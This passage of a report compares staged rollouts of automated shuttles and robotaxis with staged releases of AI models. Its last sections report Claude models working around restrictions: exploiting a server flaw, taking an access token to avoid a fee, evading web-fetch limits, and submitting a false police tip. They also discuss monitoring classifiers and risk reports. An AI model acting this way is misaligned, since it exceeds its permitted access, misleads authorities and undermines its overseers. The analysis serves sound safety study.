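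Ennis Davis, a local transport planner whom Wilson interviewed, went further, arguing that without NAVI, JTA could have kept the Skyway open and avoided layoffs. The figures support only part of this. Pausing NAVI in January will save about $4.4 million over the rest of the financial year, or 11% of the shortfall. The local share of the start-up cost, $39.5 million, is about as large as the shortfall, but it was a one-off expense that JTA had already paid. Falling tax revenue and Connexion's costs would have caused JTA financial trouble even without NAVI.

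JTA's overall ridership was also falling. *Year-over-year ridership down through two months of JTA fare pilot* (Lister, 2026) reports that after JTA cut bus fares, it carried fewer passengers in February and March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Some of NAVI's decline may therefore have been unrelated to automation.

### Conditions set before the start

Many of these arguments were hard to settle because nobody had agreed beforehand what result would justify expanding a service or closing it. The conditions sponsors set in advance were mostly for opening a service. CityMobil2's vehicles had to pass an eight-step approval procedure before they carried passengers, and NHTSA's permissions specified the route, the purpose and the expiry date. In Vienna and Columbus, the conditions for restarting were set only after someone had been hurt.

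Sponsors tended to rely on dates for later stages. Toronto's trial had an end date. JTA planned to keep attendants on board for NAVI's first year, but Wilson found them still behind the wheel in October 2026, more than three months after that year ended. A date is a weak condition for a change that affects safety, because it arrives whether or not the vehicle has improved. If the sponsor lets the date pass, as JTA did, outsiders cannot tell whether the vans fell short of a standard or there was no standard.

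JTA published a forecast of 280 passengers a day for 2035 but no intermediate target, so the average of 76 a day from the launch to the end of October 2025 was compatible with both Diamond's view and Ford's. When Diamond asked JTA in October 2025 what it would do if funding fell short, the agency said it would pursue additional funding but did not say where it might find it.

The large commitments came before NAVI had carried any passengers, although the first stage of a staged deployment is supposed to inform such decisions. In 2021, four years before NAVI opened, the city council approved the fuel tax that would pay for expansion. In April 2025, two months before the first passenger rode, JTA's board approved a plan to reserve 100 Holon shuttles, including 14 at $409,000 each.

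JTA could have set intermediate targets without much difficulty. Since Ford's case depended on particular buildings, JTA could have tied the targets to them. For example, it could have promised to review NAVI if ridership, excluding staff, had not reached a set figure six months after the hotel opened. Ford could then have defended low ridership in the first year by pointing to the unfinished hotel, and Diamond would have known when that defence no longer applied.

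A limit on cost per ride would have shown before launch that NAVI's projected ridership was too low. NAVI cost $487,000 a month to run, so a limit of $20 per ride would have required about 24,000 rides a month, or nearly 1,200 each weekday. That is more than four times the number JTA hoped to reach in ten years. JTA did not know the exact running cost in advance, but even if it had estimated half the true figure, projected ridership would have fallen well short. The board could then have chosen a busier route or fewer vans, or openly decided to pay for a demonstration.

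Thresholds can also do harm. A sponsor might fill seats with its own staff to reach a ridership target, or choose an easier route to keep disengagements low. A strict target might also force a service to close just before the development it was meant to serve opens. These risks are reasons to define the measure carefully and use more than one, but they apply just as much to a sponsor that has no written target and must defend the service to a council.

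When a trial ends unexpectedly, the sponsor's loss depends on the stage the trial had reached. Toronto has two months of test data but never learned who would have ridden its shuttle. JTA has a year of passenger data, but Oxa has left, so a replacement system would have to build up its own safety record.

Funding terms can make it expensive to act on a bad result. At the hearing in November 2025, the committee's chair, Ron Salem, asked whether JTA could pause NAVI until downtown development caught up. Ford replied that a pause would put the $25.5 million in federal and state funding at risk. By JTA's current estimate, a year's pause would have saved less than $6 million, so keeping the nearly empty vans running was the financially cautious choice. A grant agreement that let the sponsor stop at a stated threshold without repaying the money would have removed the incentive to continue.

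## Removing the attendant and widening the service

A shuttle service that gets through its first stage can expand in at least six ways, and each makes part of the earlier evidence less relevant.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What the operator has to learn again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attendant | How the software drives on ordinary days | What happens when nobody steps in |
| Higher speed | The map and the location of hazards | Stopping distances, and how far ahead the sensors must detect things |
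| Harder roads | Reliability of the brakes, steering and computers | New junctions, road users and kinds of roadworks |
| Worse weather | Behaviour on the route when it is dry | Sensor performance and grip |
| More vehicles | How a single vehicle drives | Whether remote staff can keep up, and whether one flaw affects many vehicles together |
| New city | The vehicle's basic abilities | Local streets, driving habits, signals and police practice |

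### Why it helps to change one thing at a time

Suppose an operator removes the attendant, raises the speed limit and extends the route in the same month, and collisions then increase. Any one of these changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. Going back to the old service would probably stop the collisions, but the operator still wouldn't know which changes had caused them. The fall in North Carolina's disengagements was hard to interpret for the same reason.

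Making one change at a time is slow, though, and it can miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. A shuttle might cope with rain by day and with dry nights but fail on a wet night. Six changes, each made or not made, give 64 combinations, far more than any city would test. As a workable compromise, operators can put attendants on board whenever a service opens on a new road, while the old route runs without them. With good logs, engineers can also replay a failure at the old speed and see whether it still happens.

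### Eiheiji's route to driverless service

Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture in central Japan, took about seven years to remove the driver from one short route. The national government chose the town from 33 applicants in 2016 as one of four trial sites, according to Eiheiji Town's *福井県永平寺町 自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023). The vehicles are seven-seat Yamaha electric carts that follow a magnetic guide wire in the road. They run for 2 km along a former railway line that is now a path for pedestrians and cyclists.

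The steps, as MLIT and the town describe them, mostly changed who was watching:

- From August 2020, one remote operator ran two carts in a trial with no staff on board.
- In December 2020, one remote operator ran three carts, and a safety attendant sat in the back of each.
- In March 2021, the service moved to Level 3, with one remote operator for three carts and no staff on board.
- In May 2023, it moved to Level 4, with one remote supervisor for up to three carts.

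In December 2020 the operator loosened one limit by giving each remote operator an additional cart to supervise, and tightened another by putting staff back inside the carts. Three carts then needed four people, one more than if each cart had its own driver. Although this didn't save wages, it was a sensible way to test a new supervision ratio.

Level 4 changed the remote person's legal role more than it changed the number of carts. According to MLIT, the service has no driver on board or at a remote site. The remote supervisor watches the carts and manages the service, but the cart itself must stop safely if something fails or the weather suddenly changes.

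Three authorities had to agree before the service could open.

| Approval | Authority | Date in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle can drive without a driver | MLIT's regional transport bureau | 30 March |
| The operator may carry paying passengers without a driver | MLIT's local transport office | 2 May |
| The operator may run the vehicles on this path | Fukui Prefecture's Public Safety Commission | 11 May |

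*Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023), an announcement by Japan's economy ministry (METI), lists strict operating conditions. The vehicle may travel at no more than 12 km/h. It may not operate when there is ice, when an emergency vehicle is on the route, or when darkness, fog, rain or snow would hide pedestrians from the sensors. According to the Public Safety Commission's permit, the service normally closes from late December to the end of February.

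The permit also explains why stopping is a good response on this path. Ordinary vehicles can't use it, few people walk or cycle there, and a stopped cart leaves about 1.5 metres free on its right. A full stop is therefore a convincing minimal risk condition in Eiheiji. In Las Vegas, by contrast, stopping left the shuttle in the path of a reversing truck. The Dutch ParkShuttle, which also ran without staff on board, benefited similarly from a separate track.

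The same features limit what other towns can learn from Eiheiji. In December 2022, before the driverless approval, a participant in a government working group said that Eiheiji's very restricted operating domain would not be enough for wider use (METI, *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG*, 2022). A town that wants a shuttle on an ordinary street can copy Eiheiji's approval process and control room, but it will find little evidence there of how a shuttle handles cars pulling out or vans blocking the lane.

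### The contact with a bicycle

On 29 October 2023, five months after the driverless service opened, a cart carrying four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt.

The Japan Times (2023) reported the town's findings. The cart used a camera and another sensor unit to find obstacles, but only the sensor unit had recognised the bicycle. Evidently, this was not enough to make the cart stop in time.

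Designers who use two kinds of sensor have to decide what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 100, independently of the other. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor detects something will miss about one obstacle in 10,000, while one that brakes only when both do will miss about one in 50. But braking for either sensor also means stopping for every false alarm from either one. These stops can become frequent, as they did for shuttles that braked for grass, insects and exhaust fumes.

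A local official told AFP that the town had suspended the service until it knew the cause (*Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended*). The town then had the carts' visual recognition improved, and the service resumed in March 2024. Much of the gap was the normal winter closure, so passengers lost about two months of weekend trips because of the incident. Eiheiji restarted with a stated cause and a change that addressed it, whereas the operator in Vienna had asked only for an explanation.

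The cart hit the bicycle's pedal at only 4 km/h, so the collision was very mild. But an attendant on board might have seen the bicycle and stopped the cart. The remote supervisor, who had to monitor up to three carts through cameras, did not prevent the contact.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A remote supervisor saves wages only by looking after more than one vehicle. How many one supervisor can handle depends mostly on how often the vehicles need help and how long the help takes.

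If each vehicle needs help for a share p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more of n vehicles need it at once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The North Carolina trials give two possible values for p, since the shuttle was in manual mode 1.7% of the time in Cary and 9% in Charlotte.

| Vehicles per supervisor | Overlap at 1.7% | Overlap at 9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.09% of the time | 2.3% |
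| 10 | 1.2% | 23% |

If one supervisor oversaw three shuttles like Charlotte's, two or more would be waiting for help at the same time for a total of about 11 minutes in an eight-hour day. With ten shuttles, the total would rise to nearly two hours. The actual figures could be worse, because remote help may take longer than help from an attendant on board, especially if staff have to travel to the vehicle.

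It is also optimistic to assume that vehicles need help independently of one another. A thunderstorm or a network fault can stop every vehicle on a route at once, and then even three may be too many for one person to handle. An operator could prepare by setting the ratio of vehicles to staff from measured requests for help and rehearsing a fault that stops the whole fleet.

Eiheiji Town says its three-to-one ratio holds down the cost of drivers' wages, but the service still doesn't pay for itself. Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024), a report from the Jiji Press agency, gives a total of 1,348 passengers, mainly tourists, by April 2024, or roughly 20 per day of service after allowing for the suspension. At 100 yen for an adult, they paid at most about 135,000 yen in fares. An official of the operating company said this was "not nearly enough"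 to cover its costs, and the company considered selling passengers an onboard video experience.

The same report shows how hard it would be to extend the route. A restaurant worker who had used the carts hoped they would reach supermarkets and hospitals, but in 2024 technical and legal barriers kept Level 4 vehicles from crossing junctions. A town official wanted the permit system to let the person managing operations decide when the vehicles could cross. Fukui City's transport figures for 2025 still list the driverless service, now with a video ride.

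### Japan's push for more Level 4 services

Japan's government wants many more services like this. A Cabinet Secretariat briefing set targets of about 50 sites by fiscal 2025 and at least 100 by fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. Chubu District Transport Bureau's *2027年度中の自動運転のレベル４の実現を目指して「７自治体」が取り組みます* (2026) gives a broader target for 2030 of 10,000 automated vehicles, including buses, taxis and long-distance lorries.

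In August 2026, MLIT chose 37 local projects for grants to reach Level 4 by fiscal 2027. The grants cover four-fifths of eligible costs, up to 400 million yen for projects MLIT considers models for other areas and 200 million yen for the rest. MLIT's draft terms also favoured projects with one person supervising several vehicles.

A project that has not reached Level 4 on its whole route by the deadline must repay part of the grant. The rule is meant to stop towns from running supervised demonstrations indefinitely, which is a reasonable aim after a decade of trials. But it also gives towns a financial reason to remove the driver by the deadline, whether or not the evidence supports doing so. MLIT could reduce that pressure by waiving repayment when an independent reviewer finds that a service should keep its driver for longer.

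Komatsu, on the Sea of Japan coast, shows why a town might need more time. Its automated bus runs on ordinary roads between the railway station and the airport. According to the city's plan (Komatsu City, 2025), the software was to drive about 70% of the route in an early trial, and by the last day of a longer trial in March 2024 it drove more than 90%. That month the city opened a paid, year-round service with a driver on board. It planned to apply for Level 4 approval on part of the route before applying for the whole route.

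On 13 May 2026, the bus brushed a kerb in the station's bus loop while running at Level 2. Only the driver was aboard. According to Komatsu City, the logs showed the automated steering had responded late. Investigators inspected the steering equipment and re-enacted the incident, first at the bus depot and then at the station. The city reported on the findings and the restart on 28 July.

Three weeks later, on 18 August, a bus carrying 11 passengers touched a kerb near the entrance to the same loop, again at Level 2. Nobody was hurt. Komatsu City and its partners began another investigation and put a substitute vehicle on the route. The two contacts may have different causes, but a second one so close to the first is a good reason to recheck whether the restart conditions were strict enough. The driver on board did not prevent either contact, so removing the driver would not obviously have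 made them worse.

Nationally, MLIT knows of one incident linked to automated driving in publicly supported trials in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the increase to the growing number of trials. That is plausible, but the figures don't include mileage, so the incident rate could have risen or fallen.

Technology may no longer be the main obstacle. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和８年度 総務省 地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 自動運転レベル４検証タイプ* (2026), a briefing for applicants to another government programme, summarises tests in cities, snowy regions and places with crowded radio networks. The communications and remote supervision worked reasonably well, but questions remained about daily operation, cost and especially how to repeat the results elsewhere.

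### Atlanta and Cobb County

Two new programmes in the US state of Georgia show how loosely people use the word "driverless". WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) opens by saying that the shuttles won't have drivers, but later says that an attendant is always on board to take over if needed.

The Atlanta service, ATL Spoke, opened on 5 June 2026 for 12 months. Beep, which also operated the shuttle in Charlotte, runs it free between a metro station and the Beltline, a ring of walking and cycling trails. Each shuttle has an attendant, and staff at a command centre also watch remotely. The remote supervision saves no labour yet, but it could let Beep compare what the staff there notice with what the attendant notices.

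Beep has also changed its vehicle since Charlotte, to an electric 12-passenger Karsan minibus with automated driving software. Beltline officials said the minibus met all federal safety standards and had passed the Federal Transit Administration's bus tests (Megginson, 2026, *Atlanta launches autonomous transit shuttle service*). It therefore shouldn't need the kind of import exemption that restricted earlier shuttles to one route and expired on a set date. If the trial succeeds, Atlanta will have one fewer obstacle to a permanent service than North Carolina had.

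The shuttles are scheduled every 12 to 15 minutes from noon to 10 pm, with longer hours during the football World Cup. A passenger arriving at random would wait six to eight minutes on average, about a third of the estimated wait in Charlotte. The improvement comes from running more trips rather than from better automation.

The planned next step is to extend the route north to the Atlanta University Center, a group of neighbouring colleges. The shuttle would face more varied traffic but keep its attendant, so any new trouble would be fairly easy to trace. Beep's vice president, Alex Poirot, defined success as filling a gap in transport instead of replacing an existing service. One early passenger, Wendy Darling, found the shuttle convenient but called it a "stopgap measure" that avoided the need for rail. Beep could test whether the shuttle meets Poirot's definition by asking riders how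 they would otherwise have travelled.

Nearby Cobb County approved a three-year trial in July 2026. The shuttles will run around the Cumberland district and, according to county documents, replace the current form of transit there. WSB-TV's *Driverless shuttle program to hit road in metro Atlanta county* (2026) puts the maximum cost at $7.7 million. A grant covers $6.6 million, and a local business district pays the rest. The report calls the shuttles driverless but does not mention whether staff will ride on board. It would be unwise to assume that they will run without staff, given what happened in Atlanta, and in Jacksonville, where attendants were still behind the wheel after the planned first year.

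Replacing existing transit with shuttles is a bigger commitment than adding shuttles where there is no service. If Cobb County removes its present transit when the shuttles open, passengers will have no alternative when a shuttle breaks down or a regulator stops the trial. Keeping the old vehicles available for the first months would be an inexpensive backup.

### Waymo's path to the freeway

Waymo has gone much further than any shuttle operator, and it took many of the same steps. It began testing without a driver in Phoenix in 2017. In October 2018 California gave it the state's first permit to test with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered day and night driving, including on highways with 65 mph speed limits.

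A testing permit does not allow an ordinary commercial service. In September 2021, the California DMV issued Waymo a deployment permit, which let the company charge passengers (California DMV, 2021). Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix was already open to the public by then.

California made the order of these steps more formal in April 2026. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles, and applicants must supply a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below about one in 16,700 miles. The mileage requirement can keep out an unprepared company, but most of the argument that a vehicle is safe has to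 come from the safety case.

Waymo first offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, seven years after it received a permit to test there without a driver. By then, employees and their guests had been riding on freeways for more than a year, KQED reported in *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo also worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol, then gradually admitted more riders.

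Waymo did make several changes together, however. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) also announced an extension of its Bay Area service south to San Jose, including that city's airport. Later in the month, California approved a much larger area for its cars, covering the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California. The approval allowed Waymo to drive there, but the company gave no timetable for starting service in most of the new area.

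### Construction zones and the withdrawal

Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into freeway roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | Route 101, near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure |
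| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic |

After the April events, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures. Waymo imposed restrictions again after 18 May and then recalled the software on 3,871 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

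The second of these errors shows how a rule can become dangerous on a new kind of road. Moving away from a hazard is usually right on an open freeway, but not when the space beside it is closed for workers. A year of employee rides had not removed the problem, even though Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles. One possible reason is that miles are the wrong measure of experience with closures, since a car can drive very far on freeways and meet few of them, and each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and lorries.

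Stopping, the shuttles' standard response to uncertainty, is also much less safe on a freeway. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second, and with the same braking force it needs about 29 times the distance to stop that a shuttle needs at 12 mph. Drivers behind it may not expect a stationary car. A separate recall earlier in 2026 concerned flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for the flooding.

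The events also came in clusters. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet can repeat an error several times before anyone intervenes. A single shuttle with an attendant would probably make the mistake only once. Fleet size therefore affects safety even if every car drives as well as before. An operator needs a way to warn the rest of the fleet as soon as one car makes a mistake.

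Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognising roadworks and slowed them when they might be driving through a work zone. Bay Area cars were due back on the freeways around the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

The changes were not enough, and on 11 November, after the two incidents that month, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both the deployment and driverless testing permits.

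According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident had caused no collision or injury and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The lack of injuries is good news, but it is hard to call the episodes isolated when three cars entered one closure after a recall for the same behaviour. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't settle whether its cars are safe on freeways, because its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

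### Keeping a way back

Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It kept its city service running and continued testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The company could go back one stage on freeways alone because its cars still have driver's seats and it employs people trained to use them.

The decision on when the cars can return has also changed hands. In June, Waymo's own safety bodies judged when they were ready. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV must now be satisfied that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The department has given no date. It could ask for tests on a track with many different layouts of cones and signs. To show that a car enters fewer than one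 closure in 1,000, Waymo would have to test about 3,000 varied closures without a car entering any of them. The closures would have to vary because sending seven cars past the same cones would count as little more than one test.

California has taken stronger measures before. State Assembly staff note that Cruise, which received its deployment permit on the same day as Waymo, lost both that permit and its permission to test without a driver. A partial restriction like Waymo's is easier for a regulator to use early because it leaves in place service that is working well elsewhere.

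A shuttle operator that removes its attendants can quickly lose the ability to bring them back. Once the trained staff have left and the hand-held controllers are in storage, a problem that could have been handled with a few weeks of supervised running may close the whole service. An operator that removes attendants from ten shuttles could keep enough trained people on other duties to put one back on each shuttle. This would reduce the savings in wages, so the sponsor should include the cost when deciding whether driverless service is worthwhile.

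## Applying the shuttle record to general AI systems

A general AI model can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing code and operating websites. Most are currently large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Developers also release these models in stages. A well-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that the US company OpenAI announced in February 2019.

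GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights, which are the values a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
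| --- | --- |
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text. By November 2019 it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was limited reassurance, because people who generate spam don't report it, and a small model is a poor guide to what people can do with a larger one. OpenAI also could not fully control the release schedule. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A city has more control over a shuttle trial, because nobody else can open the service early.

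### How developers stage releases in 2026

Developers of the strongest models now mostly limit access instead of size. They keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can add a restriction or withdraw a model later.

Many of the restrictions depend on capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and applies stronger safeguards if it might. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes such tests, conducted under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with tighter security against theft of the weights and with narrow limits on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied these measures as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. The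 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Under these thresholds, a model that does better on a test of dangerous skills faces more restrictions, whereas a shuttle that drives better has a stronger case for fewer. An AI model's readiness therefore depends on whether its safeguards have kept up with its abilities, which a high score on useful work cannot show.

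Developers release some models to a small group first. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company urged participants in Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme, not to run the model unmonitored. In effect, Anthropic asked its early users to fill the role of the shuttle attendant. Developers also restrict what the public version will do. Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, has safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, though Anthropic removes these safeguards for some tests.

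Outside evaluators also take part, on terms that vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a report in which Anthropic examines the dangers of its own models. The reviewers, who work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had only the report to work from. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. A company with that right could block an unfavourable review without the public finding out. Anthropic has since begun giving some evaluators access similar to an employee's.

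A developer's risk report is the closest thing to a safety case. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that the company's models from summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover threats in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. As with a shuttle's safety case, the conclusion applies only to the stated use and dangers.

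### The parts compared

| Shuttle trial | Closest match for a general AI system |
| --- | --- |
| Operating domain | The tasks, tools, data and websites the system may use |
| Attendant | A person who approves actions before the system takes them |
| Emergency stop | A refusal, or software that blocks an action and ends the task |
| Disengagement | A person takes over, corrects the work or undoes it |
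| Crash report | An incident report to those affected, a regulator or the public |

A company can enforce an AI system's operating domain by withholding a tool. An assistant that can read invoices and draft payments but has no connection to the bank cannot send money, even if it misreads an instruction. The Las Vegas shuttle had a similar limit because it could not drive itself off its map. A written instruction not to send payments is weaker, like the federal permission at Babcock Ranch, which the operator breached by carrying schoolchildren while the shuttle drove normally. The shuttle record supports building limits into the system and recording the reason for each one. A ban on sending payments may mean that the assistant failed a test or that nobody ran one, and months of good drafts would not show that it is ready to send money.

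People who approve an AI system's actions can lapse in attention, which was also the shuttle attendants' main weakness. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, asks an employee to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful request about once every ten working weeks, after thousands of harmless ones. Experienced attendants in Linköping often failed to look where they should, so it would be unwise to expect the employee to read every request carefully. The employee also needs to see the actual command or payment, because relying on the agent's own summary is like watching only the shuttle's cabin display.

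Other findings about attendants transfer less well. A shuttle attendant may have a second to react, but a payment drafted by an AI system waits until an employee approves it. When an action can wait, the problem is the employee's attention rather than reaction time. In Tokyo, pressing "GO" made the shuttle stop checking the pavement. That warning does carry over, because an approval should permit one action without turning off the other checks on it.

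An AI system can be stopped before it takes a harmful action, whereas a shuttle's brakes can act only once the vehicle is already moving towards something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, which checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

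The shuttle record shows that stopping is not always safe. The passenger in Columbus fell because the shuttle stopped. Similarly, an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in neither place, so the company using it needs to define a minimal risk condition for each task. For the database, that might mean restoring the original copy before handing over to a person. The halt should also preserve evidence of what happened, which the emergency stop in Tokyo failed to do because it cut the shuttle's power.

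Counts of human corrections have the same faults as disengagement counts. Fixing a comma and preventing the deletion of a database each count as one correction. The number will also fall if employees stop checking, which would look like progress. The shuttle trials support classifying each correction by what would have happened without it. AI developers can do this more easily than Navya could, because they can rerun a model repeatedly from a saved transcript and change one detail at a time. They still have to simulate how a website or another person would have responded.

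Incident reports need a definition of an incident, and NHTSA's definition of a crash as a physical impact would be almost useless here. A developer would have to list other kinds of harm, such as entering a computer system without permission or giving false information to an authority. It should also publish how much the model ran, so that readers can calculate incident rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives rates from Anthropic's monitoring, which found that Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That is more useful than a count alone, but it could still mean almost 100 cases in every million responses.

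### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool.

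Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes some of the workarounds. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's server that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script there that would return any file and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

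Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A shuttle stuck behind a badly parked van instead waited for someone to help. Waiting made the shuttles slow, but it also meant that an obstacle they couldn't handle rarely led them outside their operating domain. An agent that treats an obstacle as part of the problem to solve will sometimes leave its operating domain when the task becomes difficult. Shuttle sponsors saw little of this behavior, so their record cannot show how well any safeguard would contain it.

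#### The false police tip

The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

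The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic listed what the model must not do and allowed everything else, on pages chosen at random, whereas a shuttle's map lists where it may go. A rule that let the model read any page but submit forms only on test sites would have stopped the tip, even if no one had anticipated murder inquiries.

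Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible given the task. But detectives who read the tip would have had to deal with it either way. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the website's safeguard was the one that worked.

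| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by their account | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* also gives 7 October as the date of notification, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October, after the company's technical review. Either way, detection accounted for most of the delay, since nobody at Anthropic knew for 72 days that there was anything to report. Keolis had to report crashes in Las Vegas within 24 hours. A similar deadline, counted from discovery, would have brought the notice to the police forward by only about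 eight days.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains how the company found most of the cases. In July it began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model writes and does. It started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access and only later turned to tests with deliberate access. This order was sensible because the first group was more likely to contain serious incidents, but it meant that nobody who could have stopped the form was watching a test with deliberate access to live websites. A shuttle trial with neither an attendant nor a remote supervisor would have been hard to get approved.

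#### The suspension of internet access

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It says the new tools blocked every case in the report when tested. That check is useful, but engineers can usually build a monitor that catches cases they already know about. A stronger test would use new workarounds devised by people who had not built the monitor. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 varied attempts in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

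Anthropic's condition for restarting is better than Wiener Linien's in Vienna, which required only an explanation. But it doesn't include a number, so outsiders will not be able to tell how reliable the monitoring is when access returns. Rijo notes that the report also gives no totals for incidents, transcripts reviewed or runs affected. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

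EasyMile could keep testing its shuttles during NHTSA's suspension, but Anthropic stopped a form of testing when it cut off internet access. Its announcement did not extend to the products that customers use. Until access returns, the company will learn less from its own evaluations about how Claude behaves on live websites. It could recover some of this evidence by testing Claude on copies of websites on its own servers, although a copy may lack the odd scripts and misplaced tokens that led Claude astray.

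### Where the comparison breaks down

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who had advised NHTSA on safety, compared self-driving cars with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). Cummings argued that both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation, that their failures are hard to predict, and that both need continual maintenance as the world changes. The shuttles that braked for grass and exhaust fumes fit this account well. Cummings also saw a difference in consequences, since a language model may produce nonsense but a self-driving car can kill someone. That difference has narrowed since 2023 because models now also run commands on real servers.

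The differences that matter most for staging concern what a developer can limit, observe and take back.

#### Tasks without a map

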